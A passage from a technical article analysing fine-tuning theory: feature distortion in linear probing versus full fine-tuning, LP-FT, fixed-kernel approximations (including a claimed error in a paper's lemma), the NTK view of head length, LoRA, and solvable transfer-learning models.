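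In a talk on the paper, Kumar and colleagues pointed out that the result also applies to ordinary ID test data when there are very few training examples, because a small training set leaves many directions uncovered.

### What training cannot change

The first quantity that stays fixed during fine-tuning is the backbone's output Bu for any input u in S⊥, the space orthogonal to the training inputs. The gradient of the training loss with respect to B is 2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX. Since Xu = 0, multiplying this gradient by u gives zero, so Bu = B₀u throughout training.

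Any OOD input is a sum s + u, with s inside the training span and u perpendicular to it. Fine-tuning can change the features of s but not those of u, so the input's features become Bs + B₀u, and a single head has to map both parts to predictions. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. The prediction for u can still change because the head changes.

The other fixed quantity is the matrix vvᵀ − BBᵀ from the balance law. Neither fact depends on the training labels.

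### An example in three dimensions

In a small example, the target is w⋆ = (1, 1, 0) and the pretrained backbone has a single feature, B₀ = (1, 1, 0)/√2. This backbone is perfect, and the ideal head is √2 ≈ 1.414. The only training input is (1, 0, 0), with label 1. The third coordinate does not affect any prediction and is included only to make m + k less than d.

Linear probing must satisfy v/√2 = 1, so it learns v = √2 and recovers the target exactly, including the coefficient for the second coordinate, even though the training data contain no information about that coefficient.

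Full fine-tuning from v = 0 changes the head and the backbone's first entry b₁, but leaves the second entry at 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. The balance law fixes v² − b₁² at −½, and fitting the label requires vb₁ = 1. Together these give

v² = (−½ + √4.25)/2 ≈ 0.781,

so v ≈ 0.884 and b₁ ≈ 1.132. The fine-tuned model computes (1, 0.625, 0). On the input (0, 1, 0) it predicts 0.625 instead of 1, an error of 0.375.

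The backbone's first entry grew by 60%, so the head could fit the label without growing to 1.414. This smaller head is the right size for the enlarged first entry but too small for the second, which stayed the same. A larger head would not solve the problem, because if v reached 1.414, b₁ would be 1.581 by the balance law and the first coefficient would be 2.24 instead of 1.

### The lower bound

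Theorem 3.3 extends this to any number of features and training examples. Let L be the average squared error on OOD inputs. At every time during fine-tuning,

√L ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖)/(1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ].

The symbols have these meanings:

- σ_min(Σ) is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the mean square of the OOD inputs along the direction in which they vary least.
- θ is the largest principal angle between S⊥ and R₀, the space spanned by the rows of B₀. To find cos θ, project every unit vector in R₀ onto S⊥ and take the length of the shortest result.
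- φ is the head alignment error, with φ² = |(v₀ᵀv⋆)² − (v⋆ᵀv⋆)²|. If the head starts at zero, φ = ‖v⋆‖² = ‖w⋆‖².
- ε is the backbone error defined above. The bound subtracts it because the backbone's own error can partly cancel the error that fine-tuning adds.

The theorem requires cos θ > 0. If the training data fully cover some direction in R₀, cos θ is zero and the theorem gives no bound. In the one-feature case, this happens when the backbone lies inside the training span, where fine-tuning can only stretch it. Kumar and colleagues proved that cos θ is positive with probability 1 if the training span is a random subspace. They also conjectured that the smallest principal angle could replace the largest. That would imply errors in every direction outside the training span, whereas their proof shows errors only in some of them.

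In the three-dimensional example, cos θ = 1/√2, φ = 2, ‖w⋆‖ = √2 and ε = 0. If the OOD inputs vary equally in all directions (Σ = I), the formula gives 0.243, which is below the true error of 0.375.

That number is an illustration, not a guarantee, because the proof drops constant factors, and the formula as printed can exceed the true error. Suppose the target and the perfect backbone are both (0.96, 0.28, 0), and the training input is again (1, 0, 0). Fine-tuning from a zero head then ends with an error of 0.062, but the formula gives 0.070. The theorem should have an unspecified constant in front of its first term. This does not change the qualitative result that the error can never be zero with perfect features and φ > 0.

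φ is also an imperfect measure of how bad a starting head is, because it squares v₀ᵀv⋆ and so ignores its sign. Different starting heads in the three-dimensional example give:

| Starting head | Second coefficient after fine-tuning (target 1) | Error | Theorem's formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1.414 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.800 | 1.800 | 0.172 |
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.243 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.172 |
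| 1.414 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the head starts at −1.414, it stays negative and the backbone's first entry flips from 0.707 to −0.707. The resulting model fits the training example perfectly, but its second coefficient is as wrong as in any row of the table, even though φ is zero. A random head is as likely to point away from v⋆ as towards it, so the bound can greatly understate the damage.

### How the proof works

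The argument is short when the pretrained features are perfect, meaning B₀ = B⋆. Suppose that at some point during fine-tuning the model is correct on every input, so Bᵀv = w⋆.

1. The head must be ideal. On inputs u outside the training span the features are still B₀u, so being right there means vᵀB₀u = v⋆ᵀB₀u. Because cos θ > 0, the features of these inputs fill all k dimensions of feature space, which is possible only if v = v⋆.
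2. The backbone must then treat v⋆ as it did before training. Since v = v⋆, we have Bᵀv⋆ = Bᵀv = w⋆ = B₀ᵀv⋆.
3. The balance law rules this out. Multiplying its matrix by v⋆ on both sides gives (v₀ᵀv⋆)² − ‖B₀ᵀv⋆‖² = (vᵀv⋆)² − ‖Bᵀv⋆‖². The two backbone terms are equal by step 2, so (v₀ᵀv⋆)² = (v⋆ᵀv⋆)², and φ = 0.

If φ is not zero, the model's predictions cannot have been correct everywhere. For them to be correct outside the span, the head has to move to v⋆. But if the head grows along v⋆, the balance law makes the features inside the span grow along v⋆ too, and the predictions there become wrong.

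The full proof repeats these steps with an error of size Δ in place of zero. Step 1 shows that v is within (Δ + ε‖v⋆‖)/cos θ of v⋆. Step 2 needs a limit on how much B can magnify this gap. Kumar and colleagues sum the diagonal of the balance law to show that the total squared size of B is at most about k + ‖v⋆‖². Step 3 combines these two limits into an upper limit on φ² in terms of Δ and ε, which can be rearranged into a lower limit on Δ.

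The factor 1/√k in the theorem comes from that sum and is unnecessary. The rows of B₀ are orthonormal, so the matrix form of the balance law gives BBᵀ = I + vvᵀ − v₀v₀ᵀ. The backbone can therefore stretch an input by a factor of at most √(1 + ‖v‖²), however many features there are. Using this bound in step 2 removes the factor 1/√k.

The difference matters for realistic numbers of features. We can place 100 copies of the three-dimensional example side by side, each with its own feature and training input, and keep the total length of the target at √2. Full fine-tuning from a zero head then still ends with an error of 0.375, but the value of the printed formula drops from 0.243 to 0.024.

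### Why early stopping does not help

The proof bounds the OOD error at a single moment using only facts that hold throughout fine-tuning, so the bound applies to the whole path. Stopping before the features have changed much can reduce the OOD error in some cases, but not below the bound.

In the three-dimensional example, stopping training early increases the error. As the head grows from 0 to 0.884, the first coefficient rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 0.625. Both approach their targets from below, so the error is smallest at the end of training.

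Changing the training labels would not help much either, because the balance law keeps the weights on the curve v² − b₁² = −½ whatever the labels are. The best point on this curve, near v = 0.95, still has an error of 0.35.

Changing the relative learning speed of the layers does help, because it changes the balance law. If the head learns ten times as fast as the backbone, the error in the example falls from 0.375 to 0.125. Kumar and colleagues left the general analysis of layer-specific learning rates as an open problem.

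### Comparison with linear probing

To show that probing has a lower error than fine-tuning, Kumar and colleagues needed an upper bound on probing's error as well as a lower bound on fine-tuning's. They assumed that m is greater than k, that there are at least m training examples, and that the examples come from a distribution with a density on S, so they almost surely span S.

Probing learns its head only from inputs in S. If the backbone is slightly wrong, the head is slightly wrong too, and the head's error is larger if some features hardly vary across the training inputs. With high probability, the square root of probing's OOD error is at most a constant times ε‖w⋆‖/cos²θ′, where θ′ is the largest principal angle between R₀ and S. This bound goes to zero as ε does.

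The OOD error of fine-tuning does not go to zero as B₀ approaches B⋆. A random head could start with φ = 0 by luck, but Kumar and colleagues showed that φ is unlikely to be small compared with ‖v⋆‖², whatever the variance of the random values. By Theorem 3.5, the OOD error of probing divided by the smallest OOD error at any time during fine-tuning goes to zero in probability as B₀ approaches B⋆. The theorem requires the largest principal angle between the ideal features and each of S and S⊥ to be less than 90 degrees.

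This result describes a limit, but a version for normally distributed inputs gives a very strict threshold for ε below which probing beats fine-tuning. With 10,000 input coordinates, 100 features, a training span of 5,000 dimensions, 25,000 examples and a 10% chance of failure, the threshold is about 0.00002. This calculation uses the paper's approximation for the angles of random subspaces and sets unstated constants to 1. Removing the unnecessary factor of √k raises the threshold only to 0.0002. Probing may well beat fine-tuning with a much worse backbone, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

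On ID data, by contrast, fine-tuning does better than probing. Proposition 3.6 assumes that w⋆ lies outside R₀, so no head on the pretrained features gives the exact target, and that S overlaps with every direction in the space spanned by R₀ and w⋆. Probing adjusts only k numbers and generally cannot fit m > k independent directions, so its ID error is positive. Fine-tuning also adjusts the backbone. If it converges to a local minimum, its training error is zero, because every local minimum of a two-layer linear network is global. The training examples span S, so its ID error is also zero.

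This ID advantage depends on noiseless labels, and it shrinks as the features improve. As B₀ approaches B⋆, the ID error of probing approaches zero, while the OOD error of fine-tuning stays away from zero. The theory therefore predicts that full fine-tuning, compared with probing, raises OOD error more than it lowers ID error when the pretrained features are very good and the OOD inputs include many new directions.

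### What the theory shows about LP-FT

If distortion comes from a bad starting head, starting with a better one should reduce it. LP-FT therefore trains a linear probe first, then fine-tunes the whole model from the probed head. Proposition 3.7 supports this reasoning in the case of perfect features, where LP-FT has zero OOD error throughout training, while fine-tuning from a random head always has positive OOD error.

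The proof for LP-FT takes one step. Probing on perfect features finds the ideal head, so every residual is zero, both gradients vanish and fine-tuning changes nothing. The proposition therefore shows only that fine-tuning does no harm when there is nothing left to learn. It does not cover the case LP-FT is meant for, where good features need some adjustment. Kumar and colleagues describe the proposition as a first result, and in their talk they called the analysis "very toy". They could not prove any upper bound on the error of LP-FT for imperfect features.

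A slightly larger example shows why a general guarantee would be hard to get. Let the target be (1, 1, 1, 0), with training inputs that span the first two coordinates and a backbone with one feature. With a single feature, the balance law and a perfect fit to the training data determine where fine-tuning ends. The OOD errors, again as square roots with Σ = I, are:

| First three backbone entries | ε | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning from a zero head | LP-FT |
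| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 (perfect) | 0 | 0 | 0.389 | 0 |
| 0.70, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.290 | 0.467 | 0.171 |
| 0.60, 0.40, 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.433 | 0.248 | 0.336 |

In the middle row, LP-FT works as intended. Probing leaves the first two coefficients at 1.14 and 0.81. The fine-tuning stage corrects both to 1, while the coefficient for the uncovered third coordinate changes only from 0.827 to 0.829.

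In the bottom row, the backbone responds too strongly to the third coordinate. Probing keeps this mistake and ends with a third coefficient of 1.33, which LP-FT barely changes. Full fine-tuning from a zero head ends with a head that is too small for the unchanged features, which offsets the mistake and lowers the coefficient to 0.75. Full fine-tuning therefore has a smaller error outside the training span than LP-FT does, and a smaller error than it would have with perfect features. The theorem has to subtract ε because of this kind of cancellation. Kumar and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely, but partial cancellation is enough to reverse the ranking of the two methods.

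### Are good features a realistic assumption?

Ren and colleagues build on this analysis but call some of its assumptions "dubious". They mainly object that pretrained features are rarely optimal for a new task, so some change is desirable. They argue that training the probe to convergence, which leaves the features almost unchanged during fine-tuning, works well only if the features are already perfect. They also doubt that probing can bring the gap between labels and predictions to zero, because a classifier's predicted probabilities never quite reach 0 or 1 and probing often leaves many training examples misclassified. In one of their runs, a linear probe on a network pretrained on ImageNet classified only 63% of the CIFAR-100 training images correctly.

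In the linear theory, a perfect backbone would have allowed a perfect fit, so results like this count heavily against Proposition 3.7 as an explanation of why LP-FT works in practice. They count less against Theorem 3.3, which doesn't use the training labels and allows for some backbone error, but that error must be small. In the three-dimensional example, the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.243. If the backbone entirely lacks one of the k directions that the ideal features use, ε is at least √2. The bound is then uninformative with a zero head, which keeps the first term of the formula below 1.

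*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* studies a task of this kind, in which the backbone lacks one needed feature, and finds that LP-FT does not reach zero test loss on it.

The assumption of orthonormal rows also matters, because it fixes how large the pretrained features are when fine-tuning starts, and the amount of distortion depends on their size. If the backbone in the three-dimensional example starts twice as large, the error after fine-tuning from a zero head falls from 0.375 to 0.090. If it starts ten times as large, the error is 0.0002, because a large backbone barely changes when the head is small. The assumption does not restrict the ideal backbone, since the ideal head can compensate for any rescaling.

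Enlarging the backbone has the same effect on the relative error as shrinking the target. For a zero head and a short w⋆, the theorem's formula is roughly proportional to ‖w⋆‖³, so the relative error shrinks in proportion to ‖w⋆‖². Distortion is therefore an effect of rich training and almost disappears in the lazy regime. Whether it occurs in a real network depends on the scale of the features and labels as well as their quality.

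## The approximate calculation of feature length and similarity

Kumar and colleagues mainly compared new heads with fully trained ones, but probing can stop anywhere in between. Ren and colleagues asked how the features after fine-tuning depend on the number of epochs (passes through the training set) for which the head is trained beforehand. Because they consider some feature change desirable, they expected an intermediate number to be best. To see how features change, they split each update into three factors, then calculated the final features of the two-layer linear model with a fixed tangent kernel.

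According to this calculation, longer probing steadily brings the final features closer to the pretrained ones, while their length and their dot product with the pretrained features first rise and then fall. For one training example, the exact distance follows this pattern, but the exact dot product follows it only for some heads, and the exact length does not.

### Kernel, direction and energy

Take one gradient step with learning rate γ on N examples of a classification task. To first order in γ, the features of an input x change by

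(γ/N) Σₙ κ(x, xₙ) · (∇q(xₙ))ᵀ · (eₙ − pₙ).

The head gives each class a score, and q(xₙ) is the list of these scores for example n. Its gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the features. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities pₙ, and eₙ is the label written as a list, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The three factors have these roles:

- The energy, eₙ − pₙ, is the error on example n. If a model gives ten classes equal probabilities, this vector has length 0.95. If it gives the correct class 0.9 and splits the rest equally, the length is 0.105.
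- The direction, (∇q)ᵀ, converts the error into a push in feature space. A linear head pushes along its own weights, so this factor is the same for every example.
- The kernel, κ, determines how much of the push on the features of xₙ carries over to the features of x.

For the linear model with squared loss, this is again the flow equation dz/dt = (rᵀXx)v, with xᵀxₙ as the kernel, v as the direction and the residual as the energy. In a nonlinear network the kernel can change, and Ren and colleagues assume it changes slowly. They checked this on 2,500 pairs of inputs and found that the kernel changed much more slowly with a pretrained backbone than with a random one.

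Probing affects both of the other factors by shrinking the energy and giving the head a direction that fine-tuning will not have to change much. A random head starts with a lot of energy and turns quickly during the first steps, so the early updates push the features in directions that later updates may not follow. In their conference slides, Ren and colleagues recommend stopping the probe early because this leaves enough energy while still giving the head a stable direction.

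Softening the labels during probing also leaves some energy. Each label e becomes 0.9e + 0.1u, where u gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, a probe that fits these labels perfectly still has an energy of 0.095 when fine-tuning switches back to the original labels. Softening the labels only during fine-tuning reverses the sign of the error, because the probed head is too confident. Ren and colleagues call this "opposite energy". In the linear model, it corresponds to a head that overshoots its label, which makes the features shrink.

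### A bound on the distance

Proposition 1 turns the decomposition into a bound. Let E be the initial energy, meaning the average length of eₙ − pₙ when fine-tuning begins. Then

average ‖z_T − z₀‖ ≤ c·E.

The proof sums T updates, holding the kernel constant. It then replaces the kernel with an upper bound C₁, the length of the head with an upper bound C₂, and the average error at each step with its initial value. This gives c = γC₁C₂T.

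Ren and colleagues describe the bound as loose, and it gets looser as training continues, because c grows with T even after the features have stopped moving. In the one-example model with z₀ = (1, 0), a zero head and a label of 1, the features move by 0.272 in total. The bound is about 7.9 after 10 units of time and about 79 after 100.

The bound also doesn't imply that more energy causes more change. In the same example, the heads (0, 0) and (0, 1) both predict 0, so both give an energy of 1, but the features move by 0.272 with one head and 0.466 with the other. Ren and colleagues needed an expression for the final features to describe their actual movement and to separate stretching from turning.

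### Final features with a fixed kernel

The derivation in Appendix D of the paper first replaces averages over inputs with properties of the backbone. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the average squared length of the features is proportional to ‖B_T‖², and their average squared distance from the old features is proportional to ‖B_T − B₀‖². The average dot product of the old and new features is proportional to ⟨B_T, B₀⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries. For other inputs, these relations are rough. The paper derives an upper limit for the distance but writes the other two relations as equalities, which do not hold in general.

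The next step is to find B_T. The balance law links it to the final head, but Ren and colleagues had no expression for that head either, so they held the tangent kernel at its initial value. On the training inputs, this kernel is the matrix

K = X(B₀ᵀB₀ + ‖v₀‖²I)Xᵀ.

It has two parts. K_v = XB₀ᵀB₀Xᵀ comes from the gradients of the head, and K_B = ‖v₀‖²XXᵀ comes from the gradients of the backbone. With K fixed, the residual follows dr/dt = −Kr. Its total over the whole of training is therefore

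a = K⁻¹(Y − q₀),

provided that K has an inverse. The approximation also keeps the head at v₀ in the backbone's flow equation, so each moment of training adds v₀rᵀX to the backbone. The final backbone is

B_T = B₀ + v₀aᵀX.

The three measures now follow by multiplying out. Since v₀ᵀB₀Xᵀ is the initial prediction q₀ written as a row, the dot product is

⟨B_T, B₀⟩ = ‖B₀‖² + q₀ᵀK⁻¹(Y − q₀).

The squared distance is the squared size of v₀aᵀX:

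‖B_T − B₀‖² = (Y − q₀)ᵀK⁻¹K_BK⁻¹(Y − q₀).

And the squared length combines them:

‖B_T‖² = ‖B₀‖² + 2q₀ᵀK⁻¹(Y − q₀) + (Y − q₀)ᵀK⁻¹K_BK⁻¹(Y − q₀).

Ren and colleagues treat K and K_B as constants, which makes the expressions for distance, dot product and length quadratic in q₀. The distance is smallest at q₀ = Y, where it is zero. The dot product is largest at q₀ = ½Y, and the length is largest at q₀ = αY, where α lies between 0 and ½.

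The position of α is easiest to see when K_B is a fixed share ρ of the whole kernel. Suppose that the head already predicts a fraction c of every label, so that q₀ = cY, and write S for YᵀK⁻¹Y. The dot product then grows by c(1 − c)S, the squared distance is ρ(1 − c)²S, and the squared length grows by [2c(1 − c) + ρ(1 − c)²]S. Setting the derivative of this last expression to zero gives

α = (1 − ρ)/(2 − ρ),

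which falls from ½ to 0 as ρ rises from 0 to 1. In general α is a matrix, and the point αY need not lie on the straight line from 0 to Y. Along that line, however, the length still peaks somewhere between 0 and ½Y.

### Three phases of change

These turning points divide the line into three phases. The table starts from a perfectly trained head and moves towards one that predicts zero, so the energy rises from row to row:

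| Initial prediction | Distance | Dot product | Length | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| from Y to ½Y | rises | rises | rises | uncertain |
| from ½Y to αY | rises | falls | rises | falls |
| from αY to 0 | rises | falls | falls | uncertain |

The theory determines the trend of the cosine only in the middle phase, where the dot product falls while the length grows. In the other phases both quantities move in the same direction, so the cosine could rise or fall, though Ren and colleagues usually found that it fell in their experiments. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), calls the phases tiny, mild and strong adaptation. The features mainly stretch when there is little energy, but they also turn as the energy increases.

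Proposition 2 restates this in terms of probing time. The distance decreases with longer probing, while squared length and dot product follow a "quadratic trend". This restatement requires an extra step because probing does not usually move q₀ along a straight line. Gradient descent fits the strongest directions among the features first, so the predictions approach some combinations of the labels much sooner than others. If no linear head can fit the labels, the predictions never reach Y.

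### The wrong kernel in Lemma 3

Lemma 3 of the paper, which gives the turning point for the length, contains an error. The last term in the formula for ‖B_T‖² is the backbone's change multiplied by itself, so the matrix in the middle has to be the kernel of the backbone's gradients, K_B = ‖v₀‖²XXᵀ. The lemma instead defines it as XB₀ᵀB₀Xᵀ, which is K_v, the kernel of the head's gradients.

The difference between K_B and K_v is clear when the head starts at zero. With v₀ = 0, the approximate solution leaves the backbone unchanged, so the last term must be zero. K_B meets this condition, but K_v is nonzero. For z₀ = (1, 0) and a label of 1, the lemma's definition would double the squared length of features that have not changed.

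This correction doesn't change the range of α, because K_v is also a share of the kernel between 0 and 1, but it swaps the two limits. Ren and colleagues state that α approaches 0 when the backbone is much larger than the head and ½ when the head is much larger. With the correct matrix, α approaches ½ when the backbone is much larger and 0 when the head is much larger. For example, if an input and its features both have length 1 and the head has length 3, ρ is 0.9 and α is 0.09, whereas the lemma's definition gives an α of 0.47.

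The paper makes another slip in determining which layer is larger. It compares ‖B₀‖² with ‖v₀‖², but the trace of K_B also contains the squared lengths of the inputs. If XᵀX is the identity matrix, as the paper assumes here, it should compare ‖B₀‖² with d‖v₀‖², where d is the number of input coordinates. With 10,000 coordinates, a backbone of 100 orthonormal rows and a head of length 1, these are 100 and 10,000. The backbone has far more entries than the head, and its gradients supply 99% of the kernel's trace, which puts α close to 0. This matches the paper's claim about large backbones, so the two slips cancel in this case.

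Ren repeats the three phases in the thesis but omits the derivation of the length, and does not correct the lemma.

### Comparison with exact training

Even with the right matrix, treating K as a constant is inconsistent. The initial prediction is q₀ = XB₀ᵀv₀, so changing it requires changing the head v₀, and K contains the head's squared length. The quadratics are therefore valid only for comparing heads of equal length, but probing generally changes the length.

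The problem appears when the head is parallel to the features. With z₀ = (1, 0), a head of the form (c, 0) can change the features' length but not their direction, so their length and their dot product with z₀ must peak at the same value of c. The quadratic approximations peak at different values, αY and ½Y. If the kernel includes each head's own length, both peaks move to c = 0.41.

The next table shows the results of this calculation for six heads, alongside the exact values, for one training example of length 1 with label 1. Each cell lists the fixed-kernel value first, then the exact value.

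| Starting head | Squared length | Dot product | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 1, exact 1.618 | 1, exact 1.272 | 0, exact 0.272 |
| (0.5, 0) | 1.44, exact 1.443 | 1.2, exact 1.201 | 0.2, exact 0.201 |
| (1, 0) | 1, exact 1 | 1, exact 1 | 0, exact 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1.25, exact 1.414 | 1, exact 1.099 | 0.5, exact 0.466 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.284, exact 1.295 | 1.111, exact 1.120 | 0.248, exact 0.234 |
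| (1, 1) | 1, exact 1 | 1, exact 1 | 0, exact 0 |

The approximation is good for the half-trained heads but poor for the untrained ones, and its errors are large enough to change the pattern. As the head improves, the approximate squared length rises and then falls in both halves of the table, while the exact squared length falls throughout. The exact dot product rises and then falls only in the lower half. The exact distance falls steadily, as Proposition 2 predicts, but the approximate distance does not in the first three rows.

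The approximation goes wrong because it holds the head at its initial value in the backbone's equation. A head that starts at zero therefore never sends the backbone a signal, whereas in exact training the head starts growing immediately and then stretches the features. The head (0, 1) has a milder version of the same problem. The approximation keeps pushing the features at right angles to z₀, while the real head turns towards z₀ during training and begins to stretch them.

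Ren and colleagues observed that an untrained head changes direction quickly at the start of fine-tuning. Their fixed-kernel calculation leaves this out, so it is least reliable for short probing times.

### Why the length does not rise and fall

The missing effect can be put back without solving the full equations. For any number of training examples, the flow equations give an exact rate for the squared size of the backbone:

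d‖B‖²/dt = 2rᵀq,

where q is the current prediction, not the initial one. Now use the fixed kernel only for the predictions, so that r = exp(−Kt)(Y − q₀) and q = Y − r. Adding up the growth over the whole of training gives

‖B_T‖² − ‖B₀‖² ≈ YᵀK⁻¹Y − q₀ᵀK⁻¹q₀.

For a given kernel, this quantity is largest at q₀ = 0 and decreases along the whole straight line from there to Y. The peak at αY disappears because it resulted from freezing the head in the backbone's equation and is not a property of the two-layer linear model.

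A fixed kernel should work best in the lazy regime, but making training lazier does not rescue the original formula. Let z₀ = (10, 0) with a label of 1, and compare heads that predict 0, 0.5 and 1:

| Starting head | Growth in squared length, exact | Original formula | Corrected formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| (0.05, 0) | 0.0075 | 0.0050 | 0.0075 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

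When the head starts at zero, the tangent kernel changes by only 0.02% during training, so a fixed kernel predicts the output almost perfectly. The original formula still leaves out all of the growth in feature length. In this example the backbone barely changes, but the head grows from zero. By the balance law, the backbone's squared size grows by exactly as much as the head's.

For one training example, the exact formula for the final length confirms the pattern at any scale. As the prediction rises from 0 to the label, the final features get shorter, and a longer head makes them shorter still. A peak can appear if probing starts from a random head whose prediction has the wrong sign. For example, if z₀ = (1, 0) and probing moves the head from (−0.5, 0) towards (1, 0), the prediction passes through −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The squared lengths of the features after fine-tuning from these points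 are 1.443, 1.618, 1.443 and 1. This peak is at a prediction of zero, not at αY. Ren and colleagues report a rise and fall in several trained networks, and random heads are one possible cause.

The same correction explains why the dot product sometimes still peaks. The exact value of d⟨B, B₀⟩/dt is rᵀ(XB₀ᵀv), the residual times the prediction that the current head would make from the original features. With one training example and a fixed kernel, the dot product then peaks when the initial prediction is ρ/(1 + ρ) times the label. If the head is much shorter than the features, ρ is close to 0 and the peak is at an untrained head, so more probing only lowers the dot product. If the head and the features are equally long, ρ is ½ and the peak is at a third of the label. For heads of the form (c, 1) in the earlier example, the peak under exact training is at 0.31.

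*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* treats regularised fine-tuning as regression with a fixed tangent kernel, and Ren describes language models as often fine-tuning with almost static features. This may be accurate for a model's outputs, but the lazy example shows that the same approximation need not correctly predict small changes in feature length. The thesis also says that its image and molecule tasks involve substantial feature change, yet it uses the fixed kernel for those tasks.

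### The length of the head as a second control

Energy depends on what the head predicts, but two heads with the same predictions can have very different lengths. Proposition 1 hides this in the constant c. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, bring it into the open by splitting the tangent kernel of a classifier into two parts. Let V₀ be the starting head, with one column per class. For inputs x and x′ with initial features z and z′, the kernel is P + F, where

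P = (zᵀz′ + 1)I

F = V₀ᵀκ(x, x′)V₀.

P comes from training the head, whose bias terms contribute the 1, and it also appears in linear probing. F comes from training the backbone, and κ is the backbone kernel from Ren and colleagues' decomposition. For a linear model with one output and no bias, P and F reduce to the entries of K_v and K_B.

Tomihari and Sato then consider one gradient step on the whole training set. With learning rate η and errors δₙ = eₙ − pₙ, the step changes the scores by η Σₙ (P + F)δₙ and the features by η Σₙ κ(x, xₙ)V₀δₙ. The length of the head does not affect P. For fixed errors, the change in features is proportional to the head's length, and the resulting change in scores, given by F, is proportional to the square of that length. A long head can therefore correct the scores with smaller changes to the features.

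The formula for a single step gives *larger* feature changes for a longer head. A longer head leads to smaller changes only if training stops once the scores are corrected, or if the learning rate is lower. Tomihari and Sato list a lower learning rate as a separate reason for the small feature changes in LP-FT.

The one-example model shows what happens when training runs to the end. With a fixed kernel and an input of length 1, the features move by

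‖v₀‖·|y − q₀| / (‖z₀‖² + ‖v₀‖²).

The factor |y − q₀| is the energy, and the rest of the formula depends on the head's length. For a given energy, lengthening the head makes the features move more until it is as long as they are, and less after that. With z₀ = (1, 0) and a label of 1, heads at right angles to the features all start with an energy of 1. Heads of length 1, 3 and 10 move the features by 0.466, 0.299 and 0.099 in exact training, and the formula gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.099.

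Probing is likely to produce a long head when the loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Once the head classifies an example correctly, scaling up all the scores makes the model more confident and lowers the loss further, so the gradient keeps lengthening the head. Tomihari and Sato argue that this effect is stronger in probing than in full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning changes both the head and the backbone, and it can often classify every training example correctly, after which the gradient nearly vanishes. Probing changes only the head, and some errors usually remain. Squared loss does not have this effect, because it increases when scores rise above the label.

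In a classifier, changing the head's length also changes the energy, because it changes the predicted probabilities. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one scores 2 points higher than the other. Doubling the head's length doubles this gap, and the example's energy falls from 0.17 to 0.03. If the correct class scores 2 points lower instead, the energy rises from 1.25 to 1.39. A longer head thus lowers the energy of examples it classifies correctly and raises the energy of those it gets wrong.

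The feature formula also gives a short derivation of Kumar and colleagues' lemma that fine-tuning does not change the features of inputs orthogonal to the training data. With a linear backbone, every term in the sum contains xᵀxₙ, which is zero for such an input. Tomihari and Sato prove this for a single step with a fixed kernel, whereas Kumar and colleagues prove it for all of training. With a nonlinear backbone, an input's features do not change during a small step if its backbone gradients are orthogonal to those of every training example.

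The decomposition extends to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the pretrained weight matrices and adds to each a trainable product of two thin matrices. For a linear backbone, Tomihari and Sato show that LoRA leaves P unchanged and multiplies F by approximately σ²r, where r is the rank (the shared inner dimension of the thin matrices) and σ² is the variance of the random starting values in one of them. LoRA with suitable settings should therefore train much like full fine-tuning. However, their probability guarantee is weak for small ranks. Their lower bound on the probability that the approximation holds is 1 − 4exp(−(ε² − ε³)r/4), where ε sets the permitted error, and this is negative for ranks below 38 whatever ε is.

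## Solvable models that include the pretraining stage

The analyses so far assume a pretrained backbone of a given quality. If a model also includes pretraining, one can derive the backbone and calculate which source tasks and starting weights produce features that are useful for fine-tuning.

### Two related tasks in dense linear networks

The earliest of these calculations use dense linear networks, in which every input coordinate connects to every feature. In *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, Lampinen and Ganguli (2018) calculated how much one task helps another when a network learns both at once. The tasks share their inputs but have separate outputs, and label noise partly hides each task's modes. A mode is unlearnable if its strength, measured in units of the noise, is below the fourth root of the ratio of outputs to inputs, which is 0.84 for 100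 inputs and 50 outputs.

A task at the threshold becomes learnable when trained with a strong task that uses a similar input direction. If the two directions coincide, the tasks form a single mode whose squared strength is the sum of their squared strengths, so strengths of 0.84 and 3 combine to 3.1. If the directions are perpendicular, the modes stay separate and the second task only adds noisy outputs. A task that already has a strong signal gains little if the other task's input direction is very closely aligned with its own, and otherwise loses a little. The output directions make no difference. Both tasks train together, so this is not pretraining in the usual sense.

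Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, analyzed training on a source task followed by a target task. Let θ_S and θ_T be the coefficients of the source and target functions. The labels are noiseless, pretraining learns θ_S perfectly, and fine-tuning starts from the whole pretrained model, including its head. With a single layer of weights, fine-tuning changes the coefficients to θ_T within the span of the fine-tuning inputs and leaves them at θ_S outside it. The test error is therefore the squared size of θ_T − θ_S outside the span, with each direction weighted by how much the target inputs vary along it. Starting from zero gives the same formula with θ_T in place of θ_T − θ_S. So pretraining helps if θ_S is closer to θ_T than zero is in the directions outside the span, under the same weighting.

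The number of examples, n, affects which directions they miss. Shachaf and colleagues proved a bound in which the contribution of the high-variance directions falls as n^(−1.5) and that of the others as n^(−0.5). The source should therefore match the target along the high-variance directions when there are few examples, and along the low-variance ones when there are many. Shachaf and colleagues also fine-tuned on pairs of two-digit classification tasks from MNIST. With 15 training images, their bound explained 89% of the variation in results between pairs, compared with 68% for the distance between θ_S and θ_T.

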